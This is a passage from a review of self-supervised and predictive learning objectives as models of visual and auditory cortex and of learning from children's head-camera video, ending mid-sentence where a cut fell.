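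Later versions of the model added connections within and between levels. In *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex*, Klavinskis-Whiting, Fristed and colleagues (2025) found that a recurrent network trained to predict natural video reproduced several rules about which V1 neurons connect to each other. In *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction*, Klavinskis-Whiting, King and Harper (2026) built a network of three groups of units, standing for V1, V2 and MT, with feedback from each group to the one below. Removing the feedback weakened surround suppression, the drop in a neuron's response when a stimulus extends beyond its receptive field. Silencing higher visual areas in mice and macaques has the same effect.

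The best control varied how far ahead the training target lay, from the current frame to 42 milliseconds later, and kept everything else unchanged. On three measures of tuning combined, the network with no offset was least like the brain, and the one with the longest offset was most like it. Similarity to mouse visual cortex also rose once the target lay more than 8 milliseconds ahead. It stopped rising at about 17 milliseconds in V1 and a ventral area, but kept rising up to about 25 milliseconds in a dorsal area.

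The Oxford group does not claim that an animal learns these features during its lifetime. Evolution could have wired them in. The models also train by backpropagation, the standard algorithm for artificial networks, and few neuroscientists think the brain uses it in that form. The evidence mainly concerns what the finished code is efficient at.

### From pixels to features

Temporal prediction has done well on edges and motion, but predicting raw pixels has been a poor way to learn about objects. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, compared PredNet with human fMRI responses in seven visual regions. PredNet did not match any region significantly better than their own untrained network did.

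One cause is that minimising pixel error favours patterns that are less useful for recognising objects. *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (2024) separates images into the patterns that account for most of the variation in pixel values and those that account for little. Images rebuilt from the low-variation patterns alone remained informative for recognising objects. An autoencoder learned the high-variation patterns first, and learned the useful low-variation ones only if training went on long enough.

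The future is also uncertain. Suppose a bird is equally likely to turn left or right, and a pixel will be 1 if it turns left and 0 if it turns right. The squared error averages 0.5 for a prediction of 1, but only 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. The prediction that minimizes squared error is therefore a grey blur in both places the bird might be, which matches neither possible future.

V-JEPA, a family of models from Meta, avoids both problems by predicting features instead of pixels. Bardes, Garrido and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video*, trained it on about 2 million videos. The program cuts a clip of roughly 3 seconds into small blocks and hides about 90% of them. An encoder $E$ turns the visible blocks $x$ into a representation. A second network, the predictor $P$, receives that representation and the positions $\Delta$ of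 the hidden blocks $y$, and predicts what a second encoder $\bar E$ produces for them. Training lowers

$$\big\| P(E(x), \Delta) - \text{sg}[\bar E(y)] \big\|_1$$

where the bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of absolute differences, and sg means that training treats the target as fixed. The weights of $\bar E$ are a slowly moving average of the weights of $E$.

This design has to prevent collapse without negatives, and Bardes and colleagues adapt an argument from the work on BYOL to explain how it could. If the predictor is always as good as it can be, the remaining error depends on how uncertain the target is, given the encoder's output. The encoder can then reduce the error only by supplying more information about the clip. The slow average is meant to keep the targets steady enough for the predictor to stay near its best.

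Bardes and colleagues also trained a version of their model to predict pixels, using the same architecture, videos and masks. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a small classifier on its output. Predicting features gave 74.8% accuracy on ImageNet, and predicting pixels gave 73.3%. On a test of recognizing human actions, the scores were 73.7% and 68.6%, and on a test that depends on motion they were nearly equal. A modern network that predicts pixels under heavy masking still learns a good deal about objects, so PredNet's weakness must have causes besides pixel prediction.

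V-JEPA's masks also cover the same part of the picture throughout the clip, so the model fills in hidden regions from what is visible in earlier, current and later frames rather than forecasting. *You Don't Need Strong Assumptions* (2026) describes a model that does forecast features from one frame to the next. After training on the same videos, it recognised objects and actions less accurately than DINO and iBOT, two self-supervised methods that rely on altered views of an image.

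### Which parts of predictive coding help

Feature prediction also lets researchers test the parts of predictive coding separately. Gütlin and colleagues list six requirements of the theory: a hierarchy of similar levels, top-down predictions, learning from prediction errors, separate populations for predictions and errors, learning rules that use only local signals, and probabilistic predictions. Their networks are stacked autoencoders that predict upcoming video. The main version satisfies all six requirements and trains each level separately with contrastive predictive coding, one of the objectives Zhuang and colleagues had tested.

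This version matched human visual cortex significantly better than two networks trained on ImageNet labels in 7 of 14 comparisons, and significantly worse in none. Each level can therefore learn without error signals that travel through the whole network. When the researchers made the network subtract its predictions from its input, as Rao and Ballard had proposed, the match remained good in early visual cortex but fell sharply in higher areas. If each level removes whatever it can predict, the levels above lose information they need to recognise familiar things.

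The results support prediction as a way to learn, but they do not support subtracting predictions as a way to transmit signals. The support for learning by prediction also depends on the contrastive loss, which all the most successful versions used. Gütlin and colleagues also trained a network that subtracted its predictions, using a simple squared error and no altered views, and this approach did not scale well.

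### One objective for many visual areas

*Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, a preprint by Tang and colleagues, argues that one objective could shape both the dorsal and ventral streams in the human brain, so researchers would not need to propose a separate goal for each. The researchers compared families of networks with hours of human brain and behavioural recordings. They conclude that two abilities, recognising objects and recognising motion regardless of appearance, drive the visual hierarchy, and that both emerge from learning how the world changes. In an online summary, Tang (2025) reports that video models predicted responses to natural films better than image models did in both streams, and that V-JEPA was the best match.

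Video models differ from image models in more than their objective, so the ranking alone cannot show that prediction is responsible. A model that learns from video has to represent motion, which could explain much of its advantage on responses to films. The ranking is also questionable evidence for forecasting, given how V-JEPA's masks work.

Other studies disagree about whether one kind of network fits all the visual streams. Marvi (2025), in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, introduced a measure sensitive to the tuning of individual components in a population. By this measure, standard networks matched the ventral stream better than the dorsal or lateral stream. Marvi reports that linear predictivity and RSA gave high scores for every stream because neither changes much when a code's components are mixed together. A claim that one model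 fits the whole visual system could therefore rest partly on a lenient measure. By contrast, Finzi, Margalit and colleagues, in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, found that models trained for the separate behaviours usually assigned to each stream captured human responses poorly.

The architecture may matter as much as the objective. Klavinskis-Whiting and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Bakhtiari and colleagues, who used a contrastive loss to train a network with two parallel branches to predict the features of upcoming frames. The network developed representations like those of the dorsal stream, including sensitivity to the shared direction of moving dots. A single objective was enough to produce this specialisation, but the network was built with two branches.

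A more direct test of forecasting uses a model that generates video. Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, gave the model the same 3-second clips that ten people had watched in an fMRI scanner, and had it generate the next second. The model's activity while generating that second explained about 33% of the explainable variance in visual cortex, and adding the encoded clip did not improve the fit. But the encoded clip had not yet passed through any of the model's 40 layers, so the comparison favors the generation activity.

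When a closely related model reconstructed the original clip from a noisy copy, its best layer explained 30%. Forecasting still did better, mostly in higher areas, but by a much smaller margin. The forecasting model's best match came at the start of generation, when the future frames were still almost pure noise, so most of what it represented then must have come from the clip that people had seen.

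### Predicting the next glance

When people look at a scene, their eyes jump from place to place, and each pause gives a sharp view of only a small area. Konkle and Alvarez had suggested that these jumps could supply the different views that contrastive learning needs. In *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations*, Thorat, Doerig and colleagues (2025) used a related idea, building networks that predict the content of the next glance.

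A program that imitates human eye movements chose seven points in each photograph, starting at the centre. An image network, already trained with SimCLR and kept fixed, turned the small patch around each point into a list of features. The glimpse prediction network received these lists in order and predicted the next one. It was trained with a contrastive loss, using other glimpses from the same scene and from other scenes as negatives. The researchers built versions with and without memory of earlier glimpses, and with and without a signal giving the direction and length of the next eye movement.

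The networks were compared with fMRI responses to 515 scenes, using a form of representational similarity analysis (RSA). The features of a single glimpse explained about 10% of the variance among dissimilarities in the higher ventral region. After the first glimpse, the memory layer of the best network explained nearly twice as much, and this share rose with each further glimpse. Averaging the features of the same glimpses did not produce this improvement.

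Two control networks had the same architecture and training images as the glimpse network but different objectives. One learned to name the objects in the scene and explained 9 percentage points less than the glimpse network. The other learned to predict a numerical summary of the scene's caption and explained 7.5 points less. Because the controls differed only in their objective, the study is unusually good evidence for the glimpse network's objective. The best glimpse network also scored higher in this region than a large set of existing vision models, but in early visual cortex it scored lower than the best of them.

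The eye-movement signal helped the networks predict the next glimpse, since an upward movement from a beach usually leads to sky. Unexpectedly, it lowered the match to the ventral region by about 4 percentage points on average in the networks without memory. In the networks with memory, it lowered the match for two of the three main image encoders and raised it slightly for the third.

Thorat and colleagues offer several explanations. Without the signal, a network can learn only what tends to appear in the same scene, and the ventral region may represent much the same thing. Participants also kept their eyes on the centre of each picture during scanning, so the recordings may contain little of the spatial information that eye movements provide. Better prediction did not lead to a better match here, unlike in the early networks of Singer and colleagues.

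It is also unclear how much prediction contributes to the result. Without the eye-movement signal, the task is to recognise which features belong with another part of the same scene, which is close to ordinary contrastive learning on crops. The networks also relied on image encoders already trained on very large image collections. When Thorat and colleagues tried to train the encoder through glimpse prediction as well, it learned nothing useful, perhaps because the 115,000 scenes were too few or too alike. Their study therefore examines how glimpses combine into a scene, but does not show how the features of each glimpse are learned.

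### Signs of prediction in the cortex

Comparing networks with brains cannot show whether real neurons predict anything. In *Higher-level spatial prediction in natural vision across mouse visual cortex*, Heilbron and de Lange (2026) looked for prediction in electrode recordings from 32 mice viewing photographs in random order. For each neuron and photograph, they hid the patch inside the neuron's receptive field and had a network fill it in from the surroundings. The difference between the filled-in patch and the real one measured how unpredictable the patch was.

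Neurons in V1 and most of the higher areas fired less when the patch was predictable, even after the researchers accounted for contrast, edges and the animal's running speed. In V1, the effect of contrast was nearly three times as large as that of predictability and began slightly earlier. The effect of predictability did not depend on what the mice had seen recently, so it probably reflects long-established expectations about how scenes fit together.

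Heilbron and de Lange then measured predictability separately for simple and complex features. In a patch of grass, for example, the position of each blade is unpredictable but the texture is predictable. V1 neurons respond mainly to simple features such as edges, yet their firing depended most on how predictable the complex features were. This fits the idea that the cortex predicts features more than pixels. A weaker response to predictable input also fits predictive coding, though the reduction was modest, unlike the complete subtraction that had damaged the networks of Gütlin and colleagues.

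The effect in V1 was stronger in the superficial layers (layer 2/3), which send signals on to higher areas. Predictive coding assigns the error signals to these layers. *Self-supervised predictive learning accounts for cortical layer-specificity* (Kermani Nejad, Anastasiades and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a model in which layer 2/3 makes the prediction and layer 5, deeper in the cortex, provides the target.

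Layer 5 receives some input directly from the thalamus, whereas layer 2/3 receives its input through layer 4, which takes longer. Layer 2/3 therefore works with slightly old information, along with signals from higher areas about the context. Its connections to layer 5 carry a prediction of what is arriving there now, and learning reduces

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\| W z_{2/3} - z_5 \big\|^2$$

where $z_{2/3}$ and $z_5$ are the activities of the two layers and $W$ is the set of connections between them. To prevent collapse, layer 5 must also be able to reconstruct its own input. Each neuron handles both its ordinary activity and its error, so the model needs no separate population of error neurons.

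Kermani Nejad and colleagues tested the model on striped patches that either kept their orientation or turned by 18 degrees, depending on a top-down cue. The researchers could read the next patch's orientation from the output of layer 2/3 with 93% accuracy. When they removed the delay through layer 4, layer 2/3 could no longer distinguish the possible next patches. The model's rule for changing connections also agrees with experiments in which synapses from layer 2/3 to layer 5 weaken when layer 5 cells are only slightly active and strengthen when those cells are more active.

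Stripes and handwritten digits are much simpler than natural scenes. A related model, in Zenke Lab's *Understanding cortical computation through the lens of joint-embedding predictive architectures*, learns from raw video by predicting its own future features, and represents both the identity of objects and their motion. So far, the paper only outlines how the model might map onto cortical layers. Kermani Nejad and colleagues propose a more direct test, using light to silence particular connections while an animal learns. In their model, layer 2/3 stops learning to predict if it loses either its connections to layer 5 or the feedback from layer 5.

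## Speech and sound models compared with auditory cortex

Predicting missing features has also become a leading way to train networks on sound. Sparse coding had produced filters like those of the auditory nerve, but researchers compare the cortex, which turns sound into words, with much deeper networks. The two they use most often are wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, both from Facebook's (now Meta's) AI laboratory. Both learn by identifying what was in hidden stretches of a recording, much as V-JEPA does with hidden blocks of video.

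### Identifying hidden sound

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) trained *wav2vec 2.0* on recordings of people reading books aloud, with 960 hours in the smaller version. Seven convolutional layers turn the sound wave into a list of features every 20 milliseconds. The program then hides about half of these time steps from the transformer layers above. It picks 6.5% of the steps at random and hides each one along with the nine that follow, so a step stays visible with probability $0.935^{10}$, or 0.51. The hidden stretches last about 300 milliseconds on average, roughly the length of a long syllable.

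A separate part of the network receives the features with nothing hidden and assigns each time step a code, which combines one entry from each of two learned lists of 320. This allows 102,400 combinations. For every hidden step, the transformer has to pick the right code from 101 candidates. The other 100 come from other hidden steps in the same utterance, so the transformer can't find the right one by recognizing the speaker's voice. The loss is the contrastive loss that SimCLR uses for photographs, plus a term that encourages the network to use all its codes about equally often.

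HuBERT does without the line-up. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, first described each 20-millisecond frame by 39 numbers that summarise its spectrum and how the spectrum is changing. They sorted the frames into 100 clusters with k-means, a simple algorithm that groups similar points, and used the cluster numbers as targets. If $M$ is the set of hidden frames, $z_t$ is the cluster of frame $t$ and $\tilde X$ is the recording with those frames hidden, training lowers

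$$-\sum_{t\in M} \log p(z_t \mid \tilde X, t)$$

The sum leaves out the visible frames because a network trained on those could just learn to imitate the clustering. The network has to use the surrounding speech to predict a hidden frame's cluster. The clusters don't need to correspond to real speech sounds, as long as the algorithm groups similar sounds consistently. After the first round of training, Hsu and colleagues clustered the network's sixth-layer activity into 500 groups and trained a second network on those better targets.

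A supervised network is instead trained to produce a transcript or to name the word in a short clip. Two people saying the same sentence in different moods have the same transcript, so this training does not reward a network for representing the voice or the mood. Training a network to fill in hidden sound does reward this to some extent, because both affect what the missing part sounds like. Engineers often combine the two kinds of training. For example, they usually fine-tune wav2vec 2.0 on transcripts to make a speech recogniser. Brain studies have used both the original and the fine-tuned version under the same name, which has caused some confusion.

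### Speech models and people listening to stories

Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*, trained wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on only 600 hours of speech, which they consider roughly comparable to what an infant hears while acquiring language. They used linear predictivity to compare the model with fMRI recordings of 412 people (351 English speakers, 33 Mandarin speakers and 28 French speakers) who each listened to about an hour of audiobooks in their own language.

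The order of the layers matched the order of cortical stages. The first transformer layers best predicted the primary and secondary auditory cortex. Deeper layers best predicted the superior temporal sulcus, further along the temporal lobe, and the inferior frontal gyrus, which includes Broca's area. The trend continued into motor areas, some of which help control the mouth and larynx.

Millet and colleagues also varied what the network had heard while keeping its architecture the same. Each step towards the listener's own language improved the average correlation across the cortex, but by very little:

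| Comparison | Gain in average correlation |
|---|---|
| Non-speech sounds over no training | 0.006 |
| Foreign speech over non-speech sounds | 0.002 |
| Native speech over foreign speech | 0.002 |
| Native speech without labels over native speech with phoneme labels | 0.002 |

With this many listeners, even a difference of 0.002 is statistically reliable. But in the superior temporal gyrus and sulcus, an untrained network reached 67% of the score of the network trained on native speech. Training on recordings without human sounds raised this to 87%. Only the remaining 13% required training on speech, and only part of that depended on the speech being in the listeners' native language.

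A listening test with another 386 people gave further evidence for the effect of native language. They heard three speech sounds and judged whether the third was more like the first or the second. French and English speakers did better with the sounds of their own language, and the networks did better with the sounds of the language they were trained on.

Only the last row of the table tests the effect of the training objective. It is a much fairer test than most because both networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same 600 hours of speech. However, the network trained with labels may have been weak, since its English version had an error rate of 28.6% on its own test recordings. The network trained without labels averaged only 19% of the noise ceiling, although it reached as much as 74% around the primary auditory cortex. The two networks' scores differed by only 0.002,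 so a better model could easily change the ranking.

### What the layers contain

*Self-supervised models of audio effectively explain human cortical responses to speech* (Vaidya, Jain and Huth, 2022) tested four self-supervised networks, including wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, on brain responses from six people who each heard over five hours of stories. The ninth of HuBERT's 12 transformer layers gave the best predictions in auditory cortex, and the best of any speech network across the whole cortex. It did better than Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser trained with transcripts on the same 960 hours of audio, although the two networks also differ in architecture.

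Primary auditory cortex preferred HuBERT's lower layers. The angular gyrus and the precuneus, two regions that respond to meaning, preferred the upper-middle ones. To find out why, Vaidya and colleagues measured how much of each layer's success it shared with simpler descriptions of the sound. If two sets of features explain $R_1^2$ and $R_2^2$ of a voxel's variance separately, and $R_{12}^2$ together, then

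$$R^2_{\text{shared}} = R_1^2 + R_2^2 - R_{12}^2$$

For example, suppose a layer explains 9% of the variance, a list of mouth and tongue positions explains 5%, and the two together still explain 9%. The shared part is 5%, so the list adds nothing beyond the layer. Layer 9 showed roughly this pattern, explaining everything that mouth positions or simple acoustic filters could, and more. Layer 1 explained much the same variance as the acoustic filters. Layer 9 also shared much of its explained variance with word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, but the embeddings explained some additional variance in higher areas.

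### Recordings from the surface of the brain

fMRI is too slow to follow individual speech sounds. Li, Anumanchipalli and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting neural computations in the human auditory pathway*, used electrodes that surgeons had placed on the cortex of nine English-speaking patients with epilepsy or brain tumours. The patients listened to 499 English sentences. The researchers compared the recordings with five networks, scoring each against a linear model built from 208 hand-chosen features such as pitch, loudness and type of consonant.

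The paper covers the pathway from the auditory nerve upwards, but only the cortical data are recordings. For the auditory nerve and the inferior colliculus, Li and colleagues used simulated neurons from established biophysical models. A good fit at those two stages shows that HuBERT agrees with an existing theory of them, which is less direct evidence than a fit to real neurons.

| Area | Data | Best layer | Variance explained, compared with hand-chosen features |
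|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory nerve | Simulated | Transformer layer 1 | 40% more |
| Inferior colliculus | Simulated | Transformer layer 1 | 76% more |
| Primary auditory cortex | Recorded | Transformer layer 1 | 3% more, not significant |
| Superior temporal gyrus | Recorded | Transformer layer 10 | 23% more |

All the transformer layers predicted activity in the primary auditory cortex about equally well, and none clearly improved on the hand-chosen features, so this area does not fit a one-to-one match between model layers and stages of auditory processing. Li and colleagues suggest that the superior temporal gyrus may not depend entirely on the primary cortex for its input, since it also receives signals directly from the thalamus.

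HuBERT, which learned without labels, had the highest average score in every area tested except the primary auditory cortex. The comparison included a model with the same architecture that learned only from transcripts. Fine-tuning wav2vec 2.0 on transcripts did not improve its overall match to the superior temporal gyrus, and made the match of its deep layers worse. Together with the result from Millet and colleagues, these findings are reasonable evidence that a model can match speech areas well without transcripts, and that training on transcripts may even remove information that those areas keep.

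Li and colleagues also examined which parts of a sentence each layer uses. Deeper layers of the trained network gave more weight to the preceding phonemes and syllables, and the layers that did this most also best predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus. An untrained network did not show this progression. Since a transformer layer can draw on any moment in the recording, the progression must come from training on speech.

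The researchers also used a second version of HuBERT, trained on Mandarin, to test for effects of language. The English network predicted English speakers' responses to English better than their responses to Mandarin. This gap was about twice as large in layer 10 as in the convolutional layers. The Mandarin network showed the reverse pattern in three Mandarin speakers. However, each network was paired with listeners who spoke its training language, so part of the gap could reflect the network's training rather than the listeners' knowledge of the language. Millet and colleagues separated these effects more clearly by changing the network's training language while keeping the brain data the same.

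### Networks that match poorly

The studies described so far used only speech. In *Many but not all deep neural network audio models capture brain responses*, Tuckute, Feather and colleagues (2023) used fMRI recordings from two groups, of 8 and 20 people, listening to 165 two-second everyday sounds. They tested nine publicly available networks and ten of their own. The baseline was a fixed set of filters designed to imitate the known tuning of auditory cortex.

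All ten of the laboratory's own networks beat the baseline, but only five of the nine public ones did. Shuffling the trained weights within each layer pushed every network below the baseline, so architecture was not enough here. It also removed the correspondence between layers and regions, in which middle layers best predicted primary auditory cortex and deep layers best predicted the areas around it. (Linear predictivity and RSA both showed this correspondence, but they agreed only weakly on which layer of a given network was best for a region.)

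The public networks differed in so many ways that nobody can say for certain why some failed. All three speech recognisers among them scored below the laboratory's main networks, possibly because engineers usually train such systems on clean recordings. Tuckute and colleagues tested this explanation by retraining their own networks to recognise words or speakers without background noise. The retrained networks matched the brain less well for both tasks, both architectures and both groups of listeners. Training with noise improved the prediction of responses to music and pitch as well as speech. People rarely hear speech in silence, so the brain has to cope with noise whatever its objective is.

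One of the three speech recognisers was wav2vec 2.0. Tuckute and colleagues cite its poor score as a reason for caution about the results from Millet and colleagues, but they tested the version fine-tuned to output letters. We can't infer from that score how the purely self-supervised version would have done on the same sounds.

The training task also mattered. Three of the laboratory's tasks used the same clips, each with a spoken word over a background sound. One group of networks learned to name the word, another the speaker, and a third the background sound, with categories that included many kinds of music. The researchers then used the networks to predict components of the brain response that earlier work had found to be selective for speech, music or pitch. Training on words or speakers generally gave the best predictions of the speech component, and training on background sounds gave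 the best predictions of the music and pitch components. A network trained on all three tasks predicted each component about as well as the best single-task network.

Since the sounds were identical, these differences must come from the objective. This makes it plausible that the demands of particular tasks shape speech and music areas. However, Tuckute and colleagues note that the right kind of unsupervised learning might produce the same tuning, and they had no modern self-supervised network to test this.

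### Better networks, better matches

*Better audio representations are more brain-like* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2025) filled this gap by comparing 36 networks with the same two sets of recordings. The new networks came mostly from three self-supervised families, BEATs, Dasheng and EnCodecMAE, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of speech, music and environmental sounds. Many of them predicted auditory cortex better than any network in the earlier study. The advantage was clearest for the speech and music components and smaller under RSA.

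The researchers also measured how useful each network's features were for six tasks, which ranged from naming musical notes to recognising emotion in a voice. Networks that did better on the tasks matched the brain better:

| Measure of match | All 36 networks | Without the weakest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, group of 8 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Linear predictivity, group of 20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
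| RSA, group of 8 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| RSA, group of 20 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The figures are correlations between a network's average task performance and its match to auditory cortex. They are much lower in the second column, which leaves out a few networks that performed badly on every task. Most of those came from specialised engineering work, such as separating overlapping voices or removing noise from speech. Among the better networks, the match was strongly related to how well they recognised environmental sounds, but had little relation to how well they did the two speech tasks. The 165 test sounds were a broad mixture, which favours networks trained on broad mixtures.

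Pepino and colleagues tracked how closely one EnCodecMAE network, trained without any brain data, matched auditory cortex over the course of training. The match improved early and kept improving, faster in the deep layers than in the first ones. Two of the deep layers soon became less similar to primary auditory cortex but stayed similar to the region behind it.

These results give little specific support to the idea that the brain learns by filling in gaps. The clearest effect came from the training data. EnCodecMAE matched the brain considerably less well when trained on 6,000 hours of clean speech than when the same network was trained with the same objective on 800 hours of music. Dasheng was trained on 272,000 hours of varied sound, far more than the other two families, but matched the brain less well than either. Pepino and colleagues suspect that this is because most of its training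 videos had been selected for a close link between sound and picture, which leaves out much of the background noise of ordinary life.

Changing the objective had much less effect. Fine-tuning BEATs and Dasheng with labelled sounds did not significantly change their match. A network that already has features for many kinds of sound may gain little from one more task, which could explain the apparent conflict with the task effects in the earlier study. No one tracked a supervised network's match through training, and it might have risen in the same way.

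Pepino and colleagues favour a more general explanation, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that a network that can do many different tasks has fewer possible ways to represent its input, so good networks, and perhaps brains, end up with similar representations. If so, a high score shows that a network has generally useful features, whatever objective produced them. The evidence from vision fits this hypothesis less well, since Konkle and Alvarez found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not match object cortex any better. One possible reason is that accuracy on a single task is a poorer measure of general usefulness than an average over six tasks.

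### Sound without meaning

The speech networks had also predicted regions far beyond auditory cortex, including some that respond to the meaning of language. Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, asked whether the networks predicted these regions because they represent meaning. They used fMRI recordings of six people who had both read and heard the same stories. Let $A$ be a network's activity and $L$ a low-level description of the stimulus, such as the number of letters or the sound frequencies present. The researchers fitted $A$ from $L$ with ridge regression and kept the remainder,

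$$A' = A - L\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the fitted weights. They then tested how well $A'$ predicted the brain. If a network's success depended on the low-level description, the prediction should fail.

After Oota and colleagues removed low-level features, the two speech networks, wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, matched higher language regions no better than chance. For wav2vec 2.0 during listening, removing only the features of the speech sounds reduced the match in these regions by 80 to 100%. Networks trained on text kept most of their match. In early auditory cortex, however, the speech networks still predicted responses after the removal, while the text networks largely did not.

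Sound and meaning cannot be fully separated, because a short word may have only two or three speech sounds, and removing them also removes some information about the word. But the same procedure left the text networks' match to language regions mostly intact. The lack of meaning is not peculiar to self-supervised training, since Whisper, which learns from transcripts, shows it too. The finding also suggests that the overlap between HuBERT's ninth layer and word embeddings could reflect the sounds of words as much as their meanings, although Oota and colleagues did not test HuBERT.

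One response is to train the networks directly on brain recordings. *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning* (2024) introduced this method, called brain-tuning. Moussa and Toneva (2025), in *Brain-tuned Speech Models Better Reflect Speech Processing Stages in the Brain*, examined how it changes each layer. They started with wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which had already been trained on unlabelled speech. For each of eight people, they trained a copy of each model further to predict that person's fMRI responses to 25 stories, then tested it on two other stories.

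Before tuning, the upper-middle layers best predicted the higher language regions, and the last layers did no better than the early ones. After tuning, the match to these regions generally rose with depth, and the last layers predicted them best. The match to primary auditory cortex changed little overall and fell somewhat in the later layers. Tuning thus gave the networks a clearer progression from sound to language than self-supervised training had.

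Some improvement in language regions is expected because the training targets include voxels from those regions, so the tests without brain data are more informative. The tuned networks became better at identifying phonemes and at distinguishing three types of test sentence that differ phonetically, with the largest gains in the late layers. They were no better at recognising single words. Moussa and Toneva describe the late layers as richer in meaning, but none of these tests requires understanding what a sentence means. Brain-tuning also replaces the original objective with one that rewards resemblance to the brain, so the closer match does not show which objective would lead a brain to the same representation by itself.

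## Learning from a child's view, and what infant brains show

Most of the networks described so far learned from material that no child encounters, such as 1.2 million sorted photographs or 960 hours of people reading books aloud. A theory of how the brain learns should also work on a young child's experience. If an objective produces brain-like representations only from ImageNet, brains probably use a different one, or evolution supplies what the child's experience lacks. Researchers test this by training networks on video from children's head-mounted cameras. They have also begun to scan the brains of awake infants, who have had little time to learn.

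### Video from head cameras

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings of three children. Zhuang and colleagues trained a network on these recordings, and it predicted macaque responses nearly as well as one trained on ImageNet. *On the Robustness of Modeling Grounded Word Learning* puts the total at about 500 hours and notes that each child's main carer was a psychologist, so the three homes may not be typical.

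For *The BabyView dataset*, Long, Sparks and colleagues (2024) recorded more children than SAYCam did. SAYCam's cameras often missed the child's hands. The newer camera sits on a safety helmet and has a field of view tall enough to take in both an adult's face and the toy the child is holding. The first 868 hours came from 31 families, though in 24 of them at least one parent had a graduate degree. The BabyView project has since released 1,428 hours and aims for 4,000, its estimate of one year of a child's experience.

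### Useful features and a persistent gap

Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, trained a separate network on each SAYCam child's video. They cut the video into 288-second episodes, about 2,800 for the child with the most footage, and trained the network to identify which episode a frame came from. Frames from one episode tend to show the same room, people and things, so the network has to find features that last for minutes while the details change.

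Orhan and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by freezing them and training a simple classifier on their features. On ImageNet, the best single-child network reached 20.9% accuracy, compared with 1.2% for an untrained network and 16.4% for one trained on the same child's frames with an ordinary contrastive objective. The episode-trained network sometimes outperformed an ImageNet-trained network at recognising toys and things in the child's home. Networks trained on the other two children's video also recognised this child's things well, so the features were not specific to one house.

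The classifier often relied on an area of the picture larger than the cat to identify a cat. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2023) describes the same weakness in later networks, which were more sensitive to backgrounds than a network trained on ImageNet. The episode objective encourages this because the background often stays the same for five minutes.

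Better methods and more video narrowed the gap but did not close it. Long and colleagues trained DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, on several collections of images and again tested a simple classifier on ImageNet:

| Training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 1.4% |
| BabyView, 430 hours | 52.2% |
| SAYCam | 52.5% |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 430 hours | 53.3% |
| SAYCam and BabyView, 868 hours | 53.3% |
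| Head cameras on adults | 54.4% |
| ImageNet | 77.6% |

Doubling the amount of BabyView video made no difference to this score. Long and colleagues estimate from the trend across smaller amounts that the method would need more than 10 million hours of such video, or over a thousand years of continuous recording, to match ImageNet training. The extrapolation is too long to treat as a forecast, but it makes clear that a few more years of recording will not solve the problem.

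Video from adults did hardly any better, so the children's cameras are not the only cause of the 24-point gap. The test also favours networks trained on ImageNet, because its photographs come from the same collection. Long and colleagues point out that toddlers could not sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories either. The gap therefore shows how far child video falls short of ImageNet as training data, and is only a rough measure of the network's distance from a child.

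### Where toddlers look

A head camera records the scene in front of a child, but this only approximates what the child looks at. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) cites eye-tracking studies in which 80% of children's gaze fell within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's image. That area is 40 degrees across and can easily contain several toys.

Yu, Aubret and colleagues (2026), in *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning*, used eye-tracking recordings of 38 pairs, each made up of a toddler aged 12 to 24 months and a parent or other carer. Each pair played with the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The researchers cut a patch 14 degrees wide from each frame, centred on the point of gaze, and trained networks on the patches with a slowness objective. One version was SimCLR, modified to match two frames no more than a set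 time apart instead of two altered views of one picture. A simple classifier then had to recognise the 24 toys in recordings from other toddler-carer pairs.

| Centre of the patch (toddlers' video) | 14 degrees wide | About 50 degrees wide |
|---|---|---|
| Where the toddler looked | 86.3% | 80.5% |
| Middle of the camera's image | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Random points | 73.6% | 58.9% |

Cropping ordinary head-camera video to the central 14 degrees of the image gave most of the improvement. Centering the crop on where the toddler was looking added a smaller gain. A small crop often contains one whole toy and little else, which could also reduce the reliance on backgrounds seen in earlier networks.

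Networks trained with the slowness objective were more accurate when they learned from the toddlers' video than from the adults'. The difference was only about one percentage point with all recordings pooled, but networks trained on a single person's recording did significantly better with toddlers. The toddlers looked for longer at the toys they were holding. If someone's gaze moves to another toy between the two frames in a pair, the objective pulls together the representations of two different toys. Accuracy with the toddlers' video was highest when the paired frames could be up to 1.5 seconds apart, while any increase in the interval lowered accuracy with the adults' video.

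Yu and colleagues used the same networks and settings for every kind of video, so the differences in their results come from the videos. They did not compare slowness with other learning objectives, and their results cannot show that toddlers learn by slowness. The networks also started with no visual experience, whereas the toddlers had at least a year of it.

### Predicting a frame from a few patches

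Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, changed the objective instead. Their network receives one whole video frame, $f_1$, and a random 10% of the patches of a second frame, $f_2$, from 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It has to produce the whole second frame. Training lowers

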